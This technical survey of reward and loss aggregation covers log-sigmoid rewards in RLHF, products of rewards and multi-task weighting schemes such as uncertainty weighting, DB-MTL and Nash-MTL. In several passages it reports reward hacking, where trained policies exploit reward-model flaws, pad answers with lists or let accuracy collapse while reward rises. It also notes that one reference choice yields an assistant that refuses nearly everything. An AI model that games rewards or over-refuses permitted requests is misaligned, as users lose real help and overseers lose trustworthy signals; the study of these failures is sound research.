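Wang and colleagues tested the transform on Anthropic's datasets of human preferences, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each training set to train the reward models, which had 220 million parameters, and the other half to train the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps and repeated the training with different values of $\gamma$ to compare policies at the same distance from the original model.

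They first trained for one property at a time. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations of "I can't answer that". No stock reply works as a standard for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the original model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. They advise choosing a level that is good, that the model can reach, and at which the reward model is still reliable.

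Policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward at every distance from the original model, as judged by both a larger preference model and a prompted PaLM 2. They also got fewer very low and fewer very high scores. Having fewer very high scores is a good sign, because they often come from *reward hacking*, where a policy exploits flaws in the reward model without improving its responses. Policies trained on the raw reward learned to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a professional. Policies trained on the transformed reward did both much less often.

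In the ablation, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. Zero is too low for some prompts, where the log-sigmoid flattens early, and too high for others, where it is nearly linear.

The combined experiment trained for both properties, using prompts only from the helpfulness data. A response counted as a win if it beat the original model's median on both. The baseline was the weighted sum $w r_{\mathrm{help}} + (1-w) r_{\mathrm{harm}}$, using the best of nine values of $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers also tested *best-of-k* sampling, which draws up to 191 responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest combined reward.

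The transformed sum won clearly more often in both tests, and its responses had more similar scores on the two properties. The paper shows these results only as curves. Best-of-k involves no training, so the advantage there comes from the objective itself and not from its being easier to optimize. The same holds for policies that had moved only a little from the original model. When policies moved further from that model, the baseline also showed reward hacking, and the gap widened. The judge in the combined experiment was a preference model trained on the same data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

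The reference points in this experiment were lower than before. For best-of-k, where the best baseline weight was 0.5, the researchers set both at the original model's median. For training, where the best weight was 0.6, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They left the transformed rewards unweighted because they considered the references a substitute for weights. A simple calculation supports this view. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a typical response has a slope of 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. Helpfulness then has 57 per cent of the total weight, close to the 60 per cent in the best weighted sum, though its share changes as the responses improve, while the weight in the sum is fixed.

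### Later tests

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, used a more explicit threshold $\tau$. With the settings they selected, the transformed reward is

$$\begin{cases} \log(r - \tau + 1) & r > \tau, \\ 2(r - \tau) & r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

The slope is 2 below the threshold, drops to 1 just above it, and then declines. They applied this only to harmlessness, with $\tau = 0$, and left helpfulness unchanged. The policy and the reward models started from Gemma 2B. A larger Gemma model compared the new policy's responses with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the new policy won 75 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 52 per cent for helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61 per cent.

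The logarithm contributed little to this gain. Replacing it with a straight line slightly reduced harmlessness and slightly improved helpfulness. Removing the double slope below the threshold severely reduced helpfulness, as the model began to avoid answering. The baseline gave both rewards equal weight, so some of the improvement in harmlessness may come from weighting it more heavily.

An independent comparison by Fu, Zhao and colleagues, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), was less favourable to the log-sigmoid. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a single reward and compared several transformations of it. The table shows results after one pass through the data, when training on the raw reward had already led to severe reward hacking. Win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning, so 50 per cent means no improvement.

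| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate, % | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid avoided most of the collapse, but on the researchers' own test set the win rate still fell while the reward kept rising. The centred sigmoid uses $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ without the logarithm and averages it over ten responses from the starting model. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, because very large rewards make it hard for the *critic*, the network that predicts future reward, to learn. The log-sigmoid is bounded only from above.

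However, the comparison changes both the function and its reference. The centred sigmoid uses ordinary responses as references, while the log-sigmoid uses the 85th percentile, which is higher and delays the fall in slope. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was also weak, and a stronger penalty reduced hacking even with the raw reward. The result is therefore evidence against this setting of the log-sigmoid more than against the logarithm.

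Centring the reward by subtracting a reference reward consistently gave higher win rates across the sigmoid-like functions that Fu and colleagues tried. In further tests on four base models, the centred sigmoid clearly helped with three and made little difference for Qwen3-4B. Its benefit was also smaller with GRPO, which has no critic to destabilise.

A designer can combine several rewards by multiplying centred sigmoids. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that modify drug molecules. A property that should improve, such as solubility or low toxicity, gets the score $\sigma(\alpha(v - T))$, where $v$ is its value, $T$ is the target and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. The score is 0.5 at the target. A property that should stay as it is gets the product of two sigmoids, one centred at each end of a permitted range. The reward is the geometric mean of all the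 scores.

| Reward, trained with GRPO | Successful molecules, % | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.7 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of sigmoids | 48.9 | 0.59 |

A molecule counts as successful if the properties that needed to improve did so by a set margin and the others stayed within their range. The sigmoids' midpoints match this definition closely, which probably accounts for part of the gain. The same software estimated the properties during training and in the final test, so the figures do not show that the molecules would work in a laboratory.

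Gao and colleagues also tested a variant that standardises each property within its group before combining them. Half of the resulting advantages $A_i$ are negative, so they could not use the geometric mean. They used a smooth version of the minimum instead:

$$-\log \sum_i e^{-A_i}.$$

The weight on each property is $e^{-A_i}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials. Advantages of −1 and 1 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Only the gap between the advantages matters so, unlike with log-sigmoids, the emphasis on the lower one does not fade when both are very low. The success rate rose from 9.5 per cent with the arithmetic mean to 37.3 per cent with this formula, and to 47.0 per cent with the sigmoids applied before standardising. Each property still has a reference point, the group's average.

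### Zeros and weights as value judgements

A critic of products can object that the data don't determine where zero belongs, so whoever sets it decides what the assistant will be like. Of the three policies in the first table, the middling one has the largest product when both reference points are zero. If the designer raises the reference point for harmlessness to 0.2, the policy that complies with nearly everything has a negative margin and is ruled out. Above about 0.44, the policy that refuses nearly everything has the largest product, so this seemingly technical choice can make the assistant overcautious.

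Using the same zero in every situation may also be unfair. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small models to negotiate, notes that a score of 0.6 can be better than a fair deal when the parties' interests conflict and much worse than one when their interests are compatible. It therefore computes a separate reference for each scenario by taking the possible deals that waste nothing and leave neither side envying the other, then picking the one that is best for the worse-off side. This adapts the zero to the situation, but the designers still decide what counts as fair.

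Defenders of products can reply that choosing the weights of a sum involves the same kind of judgement, even when the weights are equal. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mathematics training run that weighted correctness, format and length equally. A wrong answer with the right format and length therefore earned 2 points, while a correct answer that failed on both earned only 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

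This judgement is still needed when theory favours a particular way of combining utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies adding up users' utilities by citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions on rational choice and equal treatment, the sum is the only acceptable way to combine them. But a person's choices reveal their utility only up to an arbitrary scale, so somebody must decide how one person's units compare with another's. A sum depends on these scales, while a product depends on the choice of zeros. The log-sigmoid depends on both, although a Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale by relating score differences to preference probabilities.

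The choice of zero matters even for a plain sum of rewards if the sum runs over time and the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) notes that negative rewards at each step encourage an agent to end the episode early, while positive ones encourage it to continue. The paper makes the rewards negative for a landing task, where ending usually means success.

Sums are not neutral, since they require a choice of weights, but choosing a zero is riskier. A slightly wrong weight changes the rate of exchange between rewards a little, but a slightly wrong zero can make a small margin negative, at which point the logarithm is undefined and the gradient of a raw product reverses. Sigmoids and softplus soften this effect because their slopes change gradually around the reference point. A designer can also often describe a reference point in words, and "at least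 as harmless as a polite refusal" is easier to discuss and to check against examples than a weight of 0.4.

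## Minimising a product of losses

Much of machine learning minimises *losses*, which measure error, instead of maximising rewards. In *multi-task learning*, where one model learns several tasks at once, a designer can minimise the product of the tasks' losses $L_i$, or equivalently $\sum_i \log L_i$. As with rewards, the logarithm weights each task's gradient by the reciprocal, here $1/L_i$. But a small loss means good performance, so the task that is going best now gets the largest weight, which favours imbalance between tasks instead of balance.

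### The even split as the worst point

Suppose two tasks compete for a model's capacity, with losses $L_1 = x$ and $L_2 = 1 - x$. The sum of their logarithms, $\log x + \log(1-x)$, is largest at $x = 1/2$, so the even split is the worst point when minimising it. At $x = 0.4$ the slope is $1/0.4 - 1/0.6 \approx 0.83$, so gradient descent lowers $x$. The slope gets steeper as $x$ falls, and $x$ keeps falling to 0. Starting from $x = 0.6$, gradient descent raises $x$ to 1 instead. At either end, one task has a loss of 0, the other has a loss of 1, and the product is 0, its lowest possible value. The plain sum of the losses is 1 for every $x$, so minimising it favours no split.

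The product can favour an extreme even where the plain sum favours balance. Take

$$L_1 = x^2 + 0.09, \qquad L_2 = (1-x)^2 + 0.09,$$

where 0.09 is error that no amount of training removes. The sum is smallest at $x = 0.5$, where both losses are 0.34. The product is smallest at $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.9$, where the losses are 0.10 and 0.90. It is 0.09 there, compared with about 0.116 at the even split.

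If the irreducible error is 0.25 or more, the even split also minimises the product, because neither loss can fall by a large enough percentage to justify neglecting the other. The reversal is therefore most dangerous for losses that can get close to zero.

### Why designers use it anyway

Minimising a product of losses is attractive mainly because the logarithm removes differences of scale, as it does for rewards. In a plain sum of a depth error in metres and a classification error, the task with the larger numbers may dominate.

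The reversal also does little harm when tasks don't conflict. If each loss depended only on its own parameters, every loss could reach its minimum, and the weights on the losses would affect only how quickly it did so. Tasks that share a large network may come close to this.

However, $1/L_i$ is large whenever the loss is small, whether because of its unit or because the model has nearly mastered the task. A designer who uses the logarithm to correct for differing units therefore also shifts effort towards nearly mastered tasks.

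### Three methods based on log-losses

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, arrived at log-losses indirectly. They treat each task's errors as random noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$, which the model learns together with its other parameters. For tasks that predict numbers, the combined loss is

$$\sum_i \left( \frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right).$$

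Raising $\sigma_i$ shrinks the first part and increases the second. The best value is $\sigma_i^2 = L_i$, and substituting it leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}\log L_i$ plus a constant. *Uncertainty weighting* with optimal variances therefore minimises half the sum of the logarithms of the losses. The formula for classification differs slightly but leads to the same weight, $1/(2L_i)$. The rationale is that a noisy task should get less weight, but a task can also have a large loss because the model hasn't learned it yet.

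Kendall and colleagues tested the method on street scenes, pairing depth estimation with one other task at a time. The learned weights gave depth errors of 0.533 and 0.539 pixels in the two experiments. The best fixed weights they tried gave 0.573 and 0.600, and a model trained on depth alone gave 0.640.

*MultiNet++* (Chennupati, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) minimises the geometric mean of the losses directly, a method it calls the *geometric loss strategy*. To emphasise some tasks, it multiplies this mean by the geometric mean of those tasks' losses. With three tasks, one of them emphasised, the emphasised task's loss has an exponent of 4/3 and the others have 1/3, so its fixed weight is four times as large as each of theirs.

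Chennupati and colleagues trained a network to label the objects in driving scenes, estimate depth and detect motion. On the KITTI dataset, replacing equal weights with the geometric mean raised the labelling score from 77.1 to 82.2 per cent and barely changed the other two scores. In one of the two-task comparisons, the geometric mean scored less than a point below equal weights. They write that the geometric mean makes sure all tasks progress, but the example with $x$ and $1-x$ shows it cannot guarantee this when tasks conflict.

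*Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents DB-MTL, a method that averages the gradient of each log-loss over recent batches, then rescales these averages to the length of the longest one. The rescaling cancels the $1/L_i$ weight on the shared parameters, because $\nabla \log L_i$ points in the same direction as $\nabla L_i$. The logarithm still affects the average over batches, the overall step size and the parameters that belong to a single task.

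Lin and colleagues tested the two steps separately. The table shows the average percentage improvement over training a separate model for each task.

| Dataset | Plain sum | Log-losses only | Equal gradient lengths only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (indoor scenes) | −1.78 | +0.06 | +0.76 | +1.15 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | −2.05 | −0.38 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Office-31 (object photographs) | −0.61 | +0.93 | +0.01 | +1.05 |
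| Office-Home (object images) | −0.92 | −0.73 | −0.78 | +0.17 |
| QM9 (molecules) | −146.3 | −74.4 | −65.7 | −58.1 |

Log-losses alone beat the plain sum on all five datasets, though the gain on Office-Home is well within the variation between runs. The geometric mean did less well in the same paper. It beat the plain sum on Cityscapes, where the tasks use different kinds of loss, but scored −1.63 on Office-31 and −1.58 on Office-Home, where every task uses the same kind. For any one batch, its gradient has the same direction as the log-sum's but shrinks as the losses fall, which may explain part of the gap on Office-31.

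### Signs of the reversal on QM9

The QM9 task is to predict 11 properties of a molecule, and the averages above hide large differences between them. The table gives the errors that Lin and colleagues report for four of these properties.

| Method | Dipole moment | HOMO energy | LUMO energy | Internal energy $U_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.062 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| Plain sum | 0.096 | 67.5 | 82.8 | 128.3 |
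| Geometric mean | 0.332 | 143.1 | 131.5 | 53.4 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.336 | 155.1 | 144.3 | 61.4 |
| DB-MTL | 0.112 | 89.3 | 86.6 | 60.3 |

The geometric mean and uncertainty weighting predicted $U_0$ better than a separate model did. On $U_0$ and three closely related energies, their errors were less than half those of the plain sum. But their errors were more than three times those of the plain sum on the dipole moment, and also much higher on the HOMO and LUMO energies (two energy levels of the molecule's electrons). The reversal would produce this pattern if $U_0$ and its relatives are easy to learn, so that their losses fall early and gain weight. DB-MTL, which cancels the inverse-value weight on the shared parameters, did not show this pattern.

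Even so, the plain sum has the worse average, with a shortfall of 146 per cent. About half of that comes from one other property, the molecule's spatial extent, on which the plain sum's error is almost nine times that of a separate model. Using log-losses corrected this imbalance but introduced a different one.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses log-losses mainly to handle scale. *LDC-MTL* (2025) takes logarithms on QM9, where some losses are more than 1,000 times as large as others. It also offers the simpler option of dividing each loss by its initial value. This removes the units at the start of training without giving a task more weight as its loss falls, so it is the safer choice when losses differ only in scale.

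*TRACE* (2026), which trains a model on heart recordings, uses uncertainty weighting to combine a reconstruction loss of 0.02 to 0.05 with a second loss of 4 to 8. With optimal variances, the reconstruction loss would get 80 to 400 times the weight of the second loss. The gap in scale is a good reason to reweight. The example shows that uncertainty weighting is still used, but doesn't show that it outperforms the alternatives.

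When Subedi (2026), in *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, rescaled losses by factors of up to 1,000, the overall score of uncertainty weighting fell from 0.780 to 0.637. Subedi's own method, which limits the variances and ties them to the losses in the current batch, stayed at about 0.78. With optimal variances, uncertainty weighting would not depend on scale. But training adjusts the variances gradually, and a loss 1,000 times as large requires the logarithm of the variance to rise by 6.9, so slow adjustment is a likely cause of the drop. Minimising the logarithm of each loss directly would avoid this delay, because each weight would follow the current loss immediately.

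Subedi's method also had the lowest depth error on NYUv2 among the methods compared. This is a single author's test of his own method, and it is better evidence of robustness to scale than of balance between easy and hard tasks.

### Measuring each loss from an upper bound

One way to restore the pressure towards balance is to turn each loss into a reward. Choose a bound $\mu$ above all the losses and maximise

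$$\sum_i \log(\mu - L_i).$$

Each loss now enters the objective through its margin $\mu - L_i$, which training should increase. Lowering $L_i$ raises the objective at a rate of $1/(\mu - L_i)$, so the largest loss gets the largest weight. With $L_1 = x$, $L_2 = 1-x$ and $\mu = 1$, the objective is again $\log x + \log(1-x)$, but training now maximises it and moves to the even split, $x = 1/2$. The product of the margins is the hypervolume of a single solution, so the method is called *hypervolume maximisation*.

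*Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks* (2016) treats the error on each training example as a separate loss, and so gives more weight to the examples with the highest errors. *Multi-objective training of Generative Adversarial Networks with multiple discriminators* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to image generators. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The 2019 paper uses several discriminators, each of which gives the generator one loss.

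The bound $\mu$ controls how heavily the method weights the worst loss. The table shows the weights for losses of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Bound $\mu$ | Weight on the loss of 0.1 | Weight on the loss of 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.110 | 1.1 |

Setting the bound far above the losses makes the method almost equivalent to minimising their average, but if the bound is close, a loss may reach it, and at that point the weight is infinite and the logarithm undefined. A loss that jumps past the bound gets a negative weight, so training pushes it further up.

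A fixed bound also ends up far above the losses as they fall. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore recalculate it at every step as $\mu = \delta \max_i L_i$, where the *slack* $\delta$ is greater than 1. If the losses are positive, this keeps them all below the bound. The worst loss gets at most $\delta/(\delta - 1)$ times the weight of any other, which is 21 times for $\delta = 1.05$ and twice for $\delta = 2$. *HMAMP* (2024), which uses the same loss to design antimicrobial peptides, recommends a slack slightly above 1.

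In a test on handwritten digits with eight discriminators, hypervolume maximisation produced better images than minimising the average loss. Multiple gradient descent, which solves an optimisation problem before every update to find a direction that lowers all the losses, did better still but took about seven times as long. Albuquerque and colleagues also tried slacks from 1.05 to 2, and the choice of slack mattered less as the number of discriminators grew.

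This method loses the logarithm's invariance to scale. With one shared bound, a loss on a larger scale may always count as the worst. The discriminators avoid this problem because their losses all have the same form. For losses of different forms, the designer can set a separate bound for each by judging how bad that loss may get.

### Taking logarithms of the improvements

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, keep the invariance to scale by taking the logarithm of something else. Their method, Nash-MTL, treats each training step as a negotiation between the tasks. If $g_i$ is the gradient of loss $i$ and the step subtracts a small vector $\Delta$ from the parameters, that loss falls by approximately $g_i \cdot \Delta$. Nash-MTL chooses the step of limited length that maximises

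$$\sum_i \log(g_i \cdot \Delta).$$

The disagreement point is to leave the parameters unchanged, so every task improves by zero. Zero has an obvious meaning here, unlike in most reward problems.

The best direction is a weighted sum of the gradients, $\Delta = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$, with positive weights that satisfy

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{g_i \cdot \Delta} \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad G^\top G\, \alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

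where the columns of $G$ are the gradients and $1/\alpha$ means the reciprocal of each entry. This is the inverse-value weight again, but the value is a task's improvement in the next step. A task that would improve little gets a large weight, however small its loss already is. If a loss is multiplied by 10, its gradient grows tenfold, its weight falls to a tenth, and the step stays the same.

If the gradients are at right angles to each other, each weight is one divided by the gradient's length. Otherwise, the weights also depend on the angles between the gradients. Suppose three gradients have length 1, two of them point in almost the same direction, and the third is at right angles to both. The weights are then about 0.71, 0.71 and 1. The first two tasks need less weight because a step that reduces one's loss also reduces the other's. With only two tasks, the method scales both gradients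 to the same length and adds them.

Nash-MTL balances the tasks' progress rather than their final levels. In the example with $x$ and $1-x$, any step that helps one task hurts the other, so the method stops wherever it starts, even at $x = 0.1$. Hypervolume maximisation would continue to the even split. Navon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a subsequence of the parameter values approaches a *Pareto stationary* point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. If all the losses are convex, training converges to a point where no task can improve without another getting worse. Neither result determines which of these points training reaches.

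The table shows the average percentage by which each method did worse than separate models, so lower is better and negative values are improvements.

| Method | QM9 | NYUv2 | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 177.6 | 5.59 | 22.60 |
| Sum of log-losses | 77.8 | 4.39 | 14.11 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 108.0 | 4.05 | 5.89 |
| Nash-MTL | 62.0 | −4.04 | 6.82 |

On QM9, the log-losses account for most of the gain over the plain sum. On NYUv2 they help little, and Nash-MTL is the only one of these four methods that beats separate models. Nash-MTL does less well in the independent comparison by Lin and colleagues. On QM9, it scored −73.9 on their scale, almost the same as the −74.4 of log-losses alone. On NYUv2, with a different network, it scored −1.01, below the +0.06 of log-losses alone. The advantage of Nash-MTL over a plain logarithm therefore depends on the network and the dataset.

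Nash-MTL did best in a reinforcement learning test in which one policy controlled a simulated robot in ten tasks, such as opening a window. Its average success rate over ten runs was 91 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for ordinary training of a shared policy and 90 per cent for ten separate policies. The test did not include training on the sum of the logarithms of the losses.

The method needs a separate gradient for every task, so each training episode took 40.7 seconds instead of 7.3. Recalculating the weights only once every 100 steps cut the time to 7.9 seconds and lowered the success rate to 87 per cent. A designer who cares more about some tasks can give them more bargaining power. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) multiplies each task's logarithm by a preference $p_i$, which changes the weights to $\alpha_i = p_i/(g_i \cdot \Delta)$.
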